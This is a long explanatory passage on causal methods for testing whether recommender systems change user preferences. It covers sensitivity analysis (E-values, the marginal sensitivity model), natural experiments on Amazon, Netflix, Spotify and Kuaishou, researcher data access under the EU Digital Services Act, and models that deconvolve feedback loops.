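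Now suppose that recommendations had no effect and that a hidden trait produced the whole difference. If the trait is $a$ times as common among heavy users and makes narrowing $b$ times as likely, the largest risk ratio it can create is $ab/(a+b-1)$. Setting $a$ and $b$ to the same value $E$ and solving for the observed ratio gives

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}=1.5+\sqrt{1.5\times 0.5}\approx 2.37.$$

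To explain away the claim that recommendations narrowed listening, an unmeasured trait would have to be 2.37 times as common among heavy users as among light users, and people with it would have to be 2.37 times as likely to narrow. Both ratios apply after the analyst has adjusted for everything she measured. One candidate is a settled taste in music, since listeners with one may play more of what they like from the home page and also explore less.

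A trait this strong would explain the whole difference only if every heavy user had settled. In that case, 42% of light users would have settled, and 30% of settled listeners would narrow, compared with 12.7% of the rest. If only half of the heavy users had settled, the same two ratios would produce a risk ratio of 1.31. The E-value is therefore a minimum, and most real confounders would have to be stronger. A trait could also explain the difference with one ratio lower if the other were higher. For example, a trait four times as common among heavy users as among light users would need to make narrowing only 1.8 times as likely.

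Ratios of this size occur in logs. In the Taobao study, followers of recommendations were 2.3 times as likely as ignorers to have made at least 300 clicks in three months. That comparison does not show whether a trait like heavy clicking also more than doubles the chance of narrowing.

Cai and colleagues found that recommending one Microsoft News story raised clicks on others in the same category by 1.2 percentage points. If readers would otherwise have clicked on 4% of those stories, the risk ratio is 1.3, which gives a rough E-value of about 1.9. In the invented tennis example, tennis fans were four times as common among people who saw the first story as among those who did not, and only those fans clicked on the later one. Much smaller differences in taste within a category could account for Cai and colleagues' result.

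The E-value of an estimate ignores sampling error, so analysts usually calculate a second one for the confidence limit closer to 1. If the interval for the music service started at 1.1, that E-value would be 1.43. The E-value also depends on how the analyst words the outcome. If she counts the users who kept their range (70% of heavy users and 80% of light users), the risk ratio is 1.14 and the estimate's E-value falls to 1.55, although the log is the same.

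### The marginal sensitivity model

The E-value suits a single comparison between two groups. For estimates that weight users by their propensities, statisticians use the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how wrong each propensity can be. Let $p$ be the chance of an exposure given what the log records about a user, and $\tilde p$ the true chance given the hidden confounder as well. The model assumes that the odds differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

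$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)}{p/(1-p)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If $\Gamma$ is 2 and we estimate from the log that Ruth had a 20% chance of getting a jazz-heavy page, her true chance could be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

A user's weight is one over her propensity, which is the same as 1 plus the odds *against* the exposure. Multiplying or dividing those odds by $\Gamma$ gives the range of possible weights:

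$$1+\frac{1}{\Gamma}\left(\frac1p-1\right)\;\le\;\frac{1}{\tilde p}\;\le\;1+\Gamma\left(\frac1p-1\right).$$

At $\Gamma=2$, Ruth's weight of 5 could range from 3 to 9. A user with an 80% chance of seeing the page has a weight of 1.25, which could range only from 1.125 to 1.5. Unlikely exposures therefore cause most of the uncertainty.

The invented data below cover 200 listeners, half of whom had played jazz before. The service gave each listener a jazz-heavy or folk-heavy page for one day. A month later, it showed everyone the same evenly mixed page and recorded who chose jazz.

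| Listeners | Page | Number | Chose jazz later | Weight | Range at Γ = 1.2 | Range at Γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have played jazz | jazz-heavy | 80 | 48 | 1.25 | 1.21 to 1.30 | 1.17 to 1.38 |
| Have played jazz | folk-heavy | 20 | 10 | 5 | 4.33 to 5.80 | 3.67 to 7.00 |
| Have not | jazz-heavy | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4.33 to 5.80 | 3.67 to 7.00 |
| Have not | folk-heavy | 80 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.21 to 1.30 | 1.17 to 1.38 |

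With the current weights, 45% of listeners would have chosen jazz if everyone had received the jazz-heavy page, and 35% if everyone had received the folk-heavy page.

To find the highest figure for the jazz-heavy page, the analyst gives more weight to listeners who chose jazz and less to those who did not. Doing the opposite gives the lowest figure. The weights in each row must still add to 100, because each row stands in for 100 listeners with the same recorded history. At $\Gamma=1.5$, the six jazz choosers in the third row, who normally represent 30 of the 100 listeners who had not played jazz, could represent anywhere from 22 to 42.

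| Γ | Choose jazz if all get the jazz-heavy page | Choose jazz if all get the folk-heavy page | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% | +10 |
| 1.2 | 42% to 48% | 31% to 39% | +3 to +17 |
| 1.5 | 39% to 52% | 28% to 43% | −4 to +25 |

These ranges don't include sampling error, which would widen them a good deal with only 200 listeners. The effect could be zero once $\Gamma$ reaches 4/3. At that value, a listener with an apparent 20% chance of the jazz-heavy page could have a true chance of between 16% and 25%. Errors no larger than this could produce the entire ten-point effect if they followed the least favourable pattern.

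The pattern can be so damaging because the model limits only the confounder's link with exposure and lets the confounder predict later choices as strongly as the data allow. The E-value instead requires a certain strength in both links. In *Sensitivity analysis of individual treatment effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès calculate a similar tipping point for one person at a time, the least confounding that could explain away the evidence of an effect on that person.

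### Confounding at every step

To estimate the effect of a month of pages, the analyst multiplies that month's weights, and their errors multiply too. For an exposure with probability $p$, the true weight can be up to $p+\Gamma(1-p)$ times the estimated one. This factor is close to $\Gamma$ when the exposure is unlikely, so over $T$ steps the error in one user's weight can approach $\Gamma^T$. The table shows the largest possible error when $\Gamma$ is 1.2.

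| Chance of the exposure at each step | 1 step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 237 |
| 10% | 1.18 | 5.2 | 143 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.6 | 17 |

The final estimate moves less than any single user's weight, because the weights still have to average 1. But in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show that even a little confounding at each decision can produce a bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that if hidden confounders can affect every decision, critics can almost always question the result.

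They solve this by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. When a patient arrives at hospital with suspected sepsis, doctors may decide whether to give antibiotics partly from unrecorded signs, then follow a standard protocol based on recorded measurements. A music service might resemble this if a conversation with a friend affected which artists a new listener picked at sign-up, and the service then relied only on recorded plays. Under this assumption, the error in her weight would be at most 1.2, even after 30 steps. The assumption does not fit the saxophonist, who can affect how often Ruth opens the app every day.

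Another way to narrow the range is to assume that the confounder's value at each step is independent of its earlier values. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, gives the example of earthquakes in oil fields, which might affect monetary policy in one quarter without making another earthquake more likely in the next. Rainy afternoons might affect listening in roughly the same way. Under this assumption, the analyst can work out the worst case one step at a time from the logged data, and the range stays much narrower over long periods because the hidden influence can't carry over from one step to the next.

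Most confounders of taste persist, unlike the weather. Ruth's boyfriend will probably still play the saxophone next week, and a hidden liking for jazz lasts by definition. Bruns-Smith finds that when confounders persist, existing bounds are too wide to be practical even if only one step is confounded. Namkoong and colleagues are more optimistic about confounding at a single step, and report informative bounds in simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children. Neither result helps much with a confounder that lasts all month and affects exposure every day.

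Bruns-Smith also narrows the range by limiting how much the confounder can affect what happens next. For instance, a researcher might assume that no hidden circumstance more than doubles the chance that a folk listener switches to jazz in a given week. Making this assumption requires knowledge from outside the log about people's listening.

Stored logging propensities help more. Bruns-Smith notes that if the policy does not respond to the hidden confounder, weighting remains valid even when the confounder persists, while many other methods become invalid. A platform with accurate propensities can therefore set $\Gamma$ to 1 for the pages it shows during visits. The sensitivity analysis can then focus on the parts of exposure the platform does not control, such as how often people visit and how far down the page they look.

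### Recommenders trained for the worst case

Some researchers have built these bounds into recommender systems. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis*, were concerned about confounders such as a user's financial situation, which affects both what she sees and what she buys. Their Robust Deconfounder gives every pair of user and item the range of weights above. It then alternates between finding the weights that make the model's prediction errors look worst and adjusting the model to reduce those errors:

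$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{w}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D} o_{ui}\,e_{ui}(\phi)\,w_{ui}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of all user-item pairs, $o_{ui}$ is 1 if user $u$ saw item $i$ and 0 otherwise, $e_{ui}$ is the prediction error, $w_{ui}$ is the weight, and $\phi$ is the model's settings. A second version measures errors relative to those of an existing model, to avoid trading accuracy for robustness.

Ding and colleagues tested the Robust Deconfounder on songs, coats and short videos, using feedback on randomly assigned items. They measured how often a model ranked an item the user liked above one the user did not like, which would be 50% by chance. Adding the Robust Deconfounder to ordinary propensity weighting raised this from 65.4% to 67.9% for songs, from 66.1% to 67.1% for coats, and from 65.9% to 66.8% for videos. They also simulated hidden confounding by deleting between 10% and 80% of the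 positive feedback on songs from the training data, and the method still performed better at every level of deletion.

These gains may not all come from guarding against confounders. Squared errors are never negative and the formula doesn't fix the sum of the weights, so in the worst case every weight is at the top of its range. Training against that case gives extra weight to items that users were unlikely to see, which might improve predictions for reasons unrelated to confounding.

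Li (2026), in *PUID*, a thesis project, gives each pair of user and item its own $\Gamma$. Li's reasoning is that hidden confounding matters less when recorded features already predict exposure well. He measures this with entropy, the amount of uncertainty about whether the user saw the item:

$$\Gamma_{ui}=\alpha\left[H(o)-H(o\mid x_u)\right]+\beta\left[H(o\mid x_u)-H(o\mid x_u,x_i)\right].$$

$H(o)$ is the uncertainty with no features, $x_u$ and $x_i$ are the features of the user and the item, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that Li chooses. The bracketed terms are the amounts by which the features reduce the uncertainty. The formula therefore gives a *larger* $\Gamma$ when the features predict exposure better, which is the opposite of what his reasoning implies. If the features didn't reduce the uncertainty at all, $\Gamma$ would be 0, but in the model it must be at least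 1.

In Li's main comparison, PUID with propensity weighting outperformed the Robust Deconfounder by less than one percentage point on each of three datasets. When Li removed half of the training data, PUID did worse on two of them. Given the problem with the formula, these results are weak evidence that PUID measures hidden confounding.

Both methods aim to predict whether people will like an item despite hidden confounding. They do not estimate whether seeing the item changed what people like. A recommender can work well if it ranks items accurately, but measuring a change in taste requires accurate estimates of how much people like each item, so a better ranking gives little information about the size of the change. Jung and colleagues found something similar in bail decisions. Hidden confounding can distort estimates of how likely each defendant is to miss a court date, yet an algorithm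 may still rank the defendants accurately.

### Choosing Γ

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation* that methods of this kind are valid only if the true propensities lie within the bounds set by the assumed $\Gamma$. Ding and colleagues tune $\Gamma$ on a small set of randomised data. This finds the value that gives the best predictions, which need not match the actual strength of the confounding.

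An analyst can compare $\Gamma$ with the influence of a feature she measured. She leaves that feature out of the propensity model, refits it, and sees how much each user's odds of exposure change. In the invented data, the true chance of getting the jazz-heavy page was 80% or 20%, depending on whether the user had played jazz before. Without that feature, the model gives everyone a 50% chance. Each user's odds change by a factor of four, so past jazz listening corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of 4.

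The ten-point effect became uncertain at a $\Gamma$ of 4/3. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, that is about a fifth of the strength of past jazz listening. An analyst who thought a hidden confounder might be that strong could not rule out that the page had no effect. If the effect had survived up to a $\Gamma$ of 4, she could say that only a confounder as influential as past listening might overturn it.

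This kind of benchmarking can understate or overstate the influence of hidden features. If the log contains both plays and searches, leaving out only the searches will change the odds very little, because plays carry much of the same information. It is safer to leave out related features as a group. Benchmarking probably overstates the influence of hidden features on which page the software chooses, since the software can respond only to what it records. But a hidden circumstance could easily affect how often people open the app more than anything in the log does.

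The analyst also has to decide which users to base the benchmark on. The model's bound applies to every user, and among millions there will be some whose odds change enormously when she leaves out a feature. Using the largest change would make almost any result look fragile. She could use a value that covers 95% of users, but the range would then not account for the other 5%.

Jung and colleagues average over many possible strengths of the hidden confounder instead of choosing one. They give each strength a probability in advance, then update the probabilities using the data. The traditional approach, which they call sweeping, repeats the estimate for many possible strengths. Their example uses 165,055 criminal cases in which judges may have reacted to a defendant's demeanour, which the court records leave out. In tests on synthetic data based on these cases, their method recovered the true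 effects better than sweeping, and the exact starting probabilities made little difference.

An average is easier to use than a long list of scenarios, but it depends on a specific model of how the confounder affects judges and defendants. For example, if a log fitted both the urn world and the fixed-taste world, the choice between them would depend on their starting probabilities. Showing the results across a range of $\Gamma$ makes that dependence easier to see.

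### Checking drift and the choice model

A result that survives a large $\Gamma$ still depends on other assumptions, such as parallel trends, which the analyst can test separately. In the jazz mix example, the estimated effect was 8 points. If the two groups had drifted apart by 2 points in the three months before the mix existed, the gap would have had to grow four times as fast afterwards to explain the result.

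Inferring preferences from choices needs its own check. In the invented data, the jazz-heavy page raised the share of listeners choosing jazz from 35% to 45%. Suppose for simplicity that all listeners are alike and choose according to Carroll and colleagues' formula, where $\beta$ is how reliably people pick what they value most. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, listeners' preference for folk over jazz shrinks from 0.62 to 0.20. But the same choices would result if preferences had not changed and $\beta$ had fallen to about 0.32, meaning a day of unfamiliar music had made people more willing to experiment.

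No value of $\Gamma$ covers this possibility, because it concerns how choices relate to preferences, not who saw which page. It would remain even if the service had assigned the pages at random. The analyst can calculate how far $\beta$ would have to fall to account for the whole change, as here, and then look for evidence that it did. For example, if listeners had merely become more experimental, their choices between styles unrelated to the page should also have become less predictable.

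## Can randomness already in the logs replace an experiment?

When chance decides what a user sees, her hidden tastes cannot bias the comparison. Chance already decides a good deal of what recommenders show, and an analyst who can find those cases in a log has much less need to ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. The table lists six places to look and the assumption each requires.

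| Source | What chance decides | What the analyst must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration (showing some items at random to learn about them) | Whether a user sees an item the model would not have picked | The log marks the random exposures, or contains everything the model used to pick the others |
| Sampling from a stochastic policy | Which of several candidates appears | The stored probabilities are correct |
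| Holdback groups | Whether a user gets a recommendation she qualified for | The service measures outcomes the same way in both groups |
| Overlapping A/B tests | Which version of the system a user gets | The version affects the outcome only through the exposure under study |
| Outages | Whether recommendations load | The failure is unrelated to demand and changes nothing else |
| Demand shocks | How many people land on a product's page | The shock does not change interest in the products recommended there |

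A/B tests, outages and demand shocks can each serve as an instrument if they change exposure by chance and affect the outcome only through exposure. Economists call the second condition the exclusion restriction. Suppose a music service tests a new home page on a random half of its users. The new page raises the share who see a jazz mix from 10% to 30%, and a month later jazz's share of listening is 1 percentage point higher in that half than in the other. If the page affects jazz listening only through the mix, then the mix raised jazz's share by 1/0.2 = 5 points among people who saw the mix because of the new page. If the new page also has a better search box that helps people find jazz, 5 points overstates the mix's effect.

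Luo and colleagues make this calculation for the celebrity sleep reminders. The 14.75% rise in late-night use covers everyone whose feed favoured the reminders. The estimated rise among those who saw one is 87%, which implies that only about 17% of the whole group saw one. The estimate fell to 22% by the ninth period they tracked.

Outages are harder to use. Systems tend to fail when traffic is heavy, so the people affected may be unusual, and a home page that will not load may annoy them enough to close the app. An outage also rarely lasts long enough to change anyone's taste.

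### Demand shocks on Amazon

In January 2013, the writer George Saunders promoted his book *Tenth of December* on the American television show *The Colbert Report*. Many people then visited the book's page on Amazon, and some clicked on his earlier books, which Amazon recommended there. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) uses sudden surges like this one to estimate how many such clicks would have happened without the recommendations.

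The researchers had nine months of browsing histories from 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their data. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the link a visitor had followed, so they could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, such as those from a search. They looked for shocks, which were days when a product's traffic was more than five times its median and at least five times the previous day's, and found 4,774.

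The surge of visitors is the instrument. It satisfies the exclusion restriction only if it did not also make people want the recommended products, and Saunders's appearance probably made some viewers curious about all his books. Sharma and colleagues therefore dropped a shock if direct visits to any of the recommended products had varied too much over the preceding week. Their cut-off was 30% of the size of the shock, which kept about 90% of the shocks. For those that remained, the causal click rate is

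$$\rho=\frac{\text{extra clicks on recommendations}}{\text{extra visits to the page}}.$$

Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits a week and 12 clicks on its recommendations, and a television appearance brings 500 extra visits and 15 extra clicks. The causal rate is 15/500, or 3%. At that rate, recommendations cause at most 3 of the 12 clicks in a normal week, and at least 9 of the visitors who clicked would have reached the product anyway. In real data, Sharma and colleagues found a causal rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened without them.

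Recommendations accounted for roughly 30% of all product views, and a quarter of that is about 8% of Amazon's traffic. Sharma and colleagues note that a randomised experiment with 600,000 users on a Latin American shopping site found that recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9%. The two sites could easily differ, but the agreement is encouraging. *Split-door criterion* (2016), a follow-up, again used Amazon data and found that ordinary click rates overstate the effect of recommendations by 50% to 80%.

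The constant-visits test could miss some new demand. A viewer who wants Saunders's older books may click on the recommendation instead of searching, which would keep direct visits flat even though interest had risen. The estimate of $\rho$ would then be too high, and more than 75% of the clicks would have happened anyway.

Other problems could make the estimate of clicks caused by recommendations too low. People who arrive for one particular book may browse less than the page's usual visitors. If the usual visitors respond more to recommendations, recommendations could cause more than 3 of the 12 clicks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate strictly applies only to people who take part in shocks. They also note that requiring steadier direct visits favours pages whose recommendations interest few people, which lowers $\rho$. The true figure could therefore be below the reported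 "at least 75%".

A surge in popularity might also change people's tastes directly. *Before They Were Cool* (2026) examines whether early fans abandon artists who suddenly become popular, using Last.fm histories from 2005 to 2013. Artists do not become popular at random, so the paper suggests comparing regions that received the same broadcast at different times. It could not make this comparison because its data did not include users' countries.

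### Exploration on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, use the random exploration in Netflix's recommender. They fitted a model of daily viewing to 35 days of data from about two million American users, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. The value of title $j$ to user $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt}=A_{it}B_j^{T}+\sum_r \beta_{jr}\,\mathbf 1\{j\text{ appears in area } r\}+\varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

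$A_{it}$ represents the user's current tastes, $B_j$ the title's characteristics, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ chance. The bonus $\beta_{jr}$ is what the title gains from appearing in a given area of the home page, such as the large banner at the top.

Netflix mostly recommends titles it expects people to watch anyway, which would normally make the bonus look too large. Zielnicki and colleagues control for the user, title and viewing-history information available to the recommender. They attribute any remaining variation in what the recommender shows to exploration, and assume it is as good as random.

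They checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix gave more space to one category, such as unscripted shows or films, and less to a random selection of other titles. They used the results to calculate diversion ratios, which show where viewing goes when people see less of something. If a group of titles loses 100 viewings and one film gains 20, the diversion ratio to that film is 0.2.

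The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental ones and an $R^2$ of 0.73. Some of the mismatch may arise because the researchers also had to predict which titles would fill the changed slots. They report similar bonuses when they estimated the model from randomised data instead of ordinary exploration, so exploration seems to have worked about as well as a deliberate experiment for measuring how a recommendation affects viewing.

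Zielnicki and colleagues use the model to compare the chance that a targeted user watches a recommended title with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. They attribute 51% of the gap to targeted users already being more interested in the title, 7% to the effect the recommendation would have on any user, and 42% to the additional effect it has on the users Netflix targets. Attributing the whole gap to the recommendation would therefore overstate its effect by a factor of about two.

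The model also allows for changing tastes, because it recalculates $A_{it}$ from everything the user has watched so far. But it does not measure induced preference change, because $A_{it}$ updates the same way whether a film changed the user's taste or only revealed it. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations, and their experiment tested substitution between titles.

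### Logging the item that lost

Netflix's method needs all the information the recommender had about each user. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, avoid this by having the service also log, for each exposure, at least one item that could have appeared but didn't, and how likely it was to appear relative to the item that did. Recommenders often narrow the catalogue to a shortlist before making a final choice, so many already record some of the items they didn't choose.

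In the invented example below, a music service selects two tracks for each visit and flips a coin to decide which to show.

| The two tracks | Visits | Play rate if jazz shown | Play rate if folk shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jazz | 400 | 30% | – |
| One jazz, one folk | 200 | 20% | 15% |
| Both folk | 400 | – | 10% |

Across all visits, people play 28% of the jazz tracks they see and 11% of the folk tracks, a gap of 17 points. Most of this gap arises because the service chooses two jazz tracks for people who are keen listeners anyway. Among the 200 visits with one track of each kind, where only the coin determined who saw which, the gap is 5 points.

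Ruth's love of jazz affects which two tracks the service selects, and it affects whether she plays what she sees. It does not affect the coin. The same is true of the saxophonist and of every other confounder, whether or not the log contains any trace of them. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect without knowing anything about the users:

$$\tau=\mathbb E[Y\mid \text{jazz shown, folk not}]-\mathbb E[Y\mid \text{folk shown, jazz not}].$$

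Athey and colleagues call this a conditional treatment-averaged causal effect. If the service favours one of the two tracks, the analyst weights each visit by one over the probability that the service would show the track it did, given the pair.

A service that did not store the probabilities can sometimes recover them by rerunning the system on the same inputs. The analyst reruns it until it has produced the genre the user saw a set number of times, say five. The total number of runs divided by five is an unbiased estimate of the weight. The rerun system must match the one that made the original choice. Athey and colleagues consider this more realistic for language models, whose old versions often remain available, than for recommenders that change frequently.

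The losing track, like the tracks too far down the page for Ruth to see, is a negative control for other methods. If its genre helps predict her listening in an ordinary regression that includes the genre she did see, the regression is still confounded.

However, the estimated effect of "jazz" is the effect of the jazz tracks this service picks. If those tracks are also longer and have fewer lyrics than its other tracks, the estimate includes the effects of length and lyrics. A service deciding whether to show more jazz can use that estimate, but a psychologist could not use it to learn what jazz itself does. The method also gives no estimate for the 800 visits with two tracks of the same genre. These visits probably include the listeners with the strongest tastes, who matter most to anyone worried about narrowing. Athey and colleagues also advise dropping pairs in which one item almost always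 wins, because the rare exceptions would get enormous weights.

Both tracks come from the same recommender, so comparing them cannot show what people would like if they had never used it. The method also does not measure the combined effect of a month of pages, where each page depends on how the user responded to earlier ones.

### Random videos and withheld recommendations

Researchers without access to a company's systems can get random exposures from public datasets. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks in spring 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one picked uniformly at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. The dataset contains 1,186,059 of these random exposures to 27,285 users, along with their ordinary viewing during the same period and the two weeks before it.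 Unlike the Open Bandit Dataset, it has user identifiers, so an analyst can follow the same person across visits.

The random videos are more useful for measuring users' taste than for changing it. If people become more likely to finish a random video about dogs during the two weeks, the recommender's choice of which dog videos to show cannot explain the rise. But the average user saw only 43 random videos, compared with nearly 12,000 ordinary recommendations over the month. If one video in fifty is about dogs, that user saw about one random dog video. An analyst could use the random videos to track the average taste of a large group, but the ordinary feed, which is much more likely to have changed that taste, was not random.

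Gao and colleagues also removed everyone who saw fewer than ten random videos, which left fewer than one in seven of the original users and skewed the sample towards heavy users of the app. The company did not disclose the probability of inserting a random video. Analysts can still compare the random videos with one another, but they cannot calculate how likely a user was to see one at all.

Spotify has a different kind of random variation because it withholds some recommendations from a small random share of the users who qualify for them. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, use this holdback data to find people who would have played the recommended item anyway. They show that one cannot simply subtract the holdback group's play rate from the play rate among people who saw the recommendation, because Spotify counts plays within minutes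 or hours of a recommendation but within two days for the holdback group.

For example, suppose 10% of people who see a recommended album play it within a few hours, and 8% of the holdback group play it within two days. Subtraction gives an estimated effect of 2 points. If another 5% of those who saw the recommendation play the album later in the two days, the true effect is 7 points.

Spotify also records withheld recommendations when its servers would have sent them, but records delivered ones only when they reach the user's device. The two counts differ by about 30%, so the groups are not perfectly comparable even though the assignment was random.

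Vlontzos and colleagues therefore use the two rates separately. Their system recommends an item only if the user is likely to play it after a recommendation and unlikely to play it without one. In a test on millions of users, this rule reduced the number of recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%.

They infer that about 93% of Spotify's recommendations already lead people to things they would not have found alone. The test does not support this, because the size of the reduction depends on thresholds they set partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations. The result suggests that the other 7% were largely dispensable, but a stricter threshold might have shown that many of the 93% were too.

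### From the next click to a lasting taste

The outcomes in these studies come soon after the exposure: a visit to another Amazon page, a day's viewing on Netflix, a play within two days on Spotify. None of them shows that a person would later make a different choice from the same options.

Waiting a month before measuring does not solve the problem by itself. If Ruth plays a jazz track placed at random on her page, the service may show her more jazz for weeks, much as the celebrity reminders may have led to more celebrity clips. The random exposure then causes her later plays, but it does so by changing her page.

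The outcome therefore has to be either what people choose from a common menu (a page that does not depend on their history) or what they look for on their own. A music service could run the following study.

1. Every participant gets the same test page of twenty tracks by unfamiliar artists, with equal numbers from several styles in random order.
2. For four weeks, a random half of the participants get a recommender that gives jazz three times its usual space. The other half keep the usual one.
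3. For the next four weeks, everyone has the usual recommender.
4. Everyone then gets a second test page with new tracks, and a third one two months later. The service also records searches and library plays throughout.
5. The analyst compares the groups as originally assigned, including people who ignored the jazz. The service emails the test pages to anyone who has left.

Randomising people instead of single page views gives each person sustained exposure to jazz, which ordinary exploration almost never does. The table shows three patterns the study might find, measured as differences in jazz's share of plays between the two groups.

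| What happened | Personal home page | Test page | Searches and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service kept showing more jazz | +8 points | 0 | 0 |
| People learned where to find jazz | +8 points | 0 | +3 points |
| People came to prefer jazz | +8 points | +4 points | +3 points |

The last pattern could also appear if people had become more adventurous in general or learned that they already liked jazz. The service could test the first explanation by checking whether they also pick more Tuvan throat singing from the test page, and the second by asking them at the start how much they expect to enjoy each style.

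During the second four weeks, the usual recommender will still show more jazz to people who played it in the first four. This extra jazz is part of the effect if the question is how the jazz-heavy policy affected people's tastes. To isolate the effect of the first four weeks, the service would have to keep plays from those weeks out of the recommender's data.

The study would have to be large. If 20% of people choose jazz from a test page, detecting a difference of one percentage point with 80% power takes about 25,000 people in each group. If only a quarter of them use the home page enough to notice the jazz, the average effect falls to a quarter and each group needs about 400,000 people. The Netflix experiment had larger groups than that. Time is probably the greater obstacle, since companies often run short tests. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compares ways of promoting new music on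 YouTube Music's home page, had two weeks for most of its tests and describes this as too short to see whether people's repertoires grow.

A platform's logs might already contain the necessary randomness. For example, an old A/B test could have given two random groups different amounts of jazz for weeks, and later exploration could have shown both groups random tracks from one fixed pool. The analyst would compare how the groups responded to those tracks. Exploration restricted to a shortlist based on each user's history would not work, because the two groups would get different shortlists. Responses to KuaiRand's random videos are the right kind of outcome, but the dataset would also have to include random differences in what people had watched beforehand.

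### What outside researchers can obtain

Companies usually keep their holdback groups, exploration records and A/B assignments private. Everyone who worked on the Netflix study had been a Netflix employee or paid contractor, and Spotify staff did the Spotify study. KuaiRand and the Open Bandit Dataset are exceptions that anyone can study. Sharma and colleagues did not need Amazon's cooperation, but they needed Microsoft's toolbar data, and two of the three researchers worked at Microsoft.

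Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to some of this data. It covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve them and, if it does, sends the platform a formal request for the data. That country is Ireland for YouTube and TikTok, and Luxembourg for Amazon. Detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and their examples of data that researchers may request include people's exposure histories, data about recommendations and the results of A/B tests.

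The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors, public health or elections. A study of whether a video app gives teenagers a taste for extreme dieting advice would probably qualify, but one about a taste for jazz probably would not. Netflix and Spotify were not on the Commission's list when the rules took effect. Another part of Article 40 gives researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts, but this data does not show what any one person saw.

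A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would threaten security or trade secrets. A platform that never stored its logging propensities cannot hand them over. Article 40 also does not require a platform to randomise anything, so an outside researcher may be able to get the records of an old A/B test but cannot make the platform show everyone the same test page afterwards.

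## Can a model of the feedback loop recover or predict preference change?

Researchers who can't run an experiment or find a natural experiment in the logs can instead write down equations for the feedback loop. They might solve the equations backwards to remove a recommender's influence from old data, or run them forwards to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes before a company releases it. Either way, they have to assume something about how people respond to recommendations.

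### Subtracting the recommender from old ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to work out which ratings on a site are due to its recommender. They use only a table of users, items and ratings, without dates or exposures, and treat the observed ratings as a sum:

$$R_{\text{obs}}=R_{\text{true}}+R_{\text{recom}}.$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ contains the ratings people would have given without the recommender, including any that friends or advertisements prompted. $R_{\text{recom}}$ is what the recommender added.

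Their model recommender suggests items similar to the ones a person already rates highly, and it counts two items as similar if the same people like both. Some users follow the suggestions and agree with them. Their new ratings make the items look even more similar, which affects the next round of suggestions. After some rescaling of the ratings, all the rounds together give

$$\hat R_{\text{obs}}=\hat R_{\text{true}}\left(I+\alpha S+\alpha^2S^2+\alpha^3S^3+\dots\right),\qquad S=\hat R_{\text{true}}^{T}\hat R_{\text{true}},$$

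where $S$ holds the similarities between items and $I$ (the identity matrix) stands for the original ratings. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is roughly the probability that a user follows a recommendation and agrees with it.

To undo the loop, Sinha and colleagues use a singular value decomposition. This splits a table of ratings into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like every *Star Trek* film, and gives each pattern a number $\sigma$ for its strength. In their model, the loop keeps the patterns but makes them stronger, and it exaggerates strong patterns the most. Each pattern's original strength is

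$$\sigma_{\text{true}}=-\frac{1}{2\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}+\frac1\alpha}.$$

The table applies this formula to a strong pattern and a weak one.

| | Strong pattern | Weak pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Corrected with α = 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| Corrected with α = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Corrected with α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 1.9 |

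The answer depends heavily on $\alpha$, which the ratings don't determine. For every value of $\alpha$, the formula produces a set of "true" ratings that the loop would turn into exactly the observed ratings. A site with a powerful recommender and a site with almost none could therefore have identical ratings, much like the urn world and the fixed-taste world.

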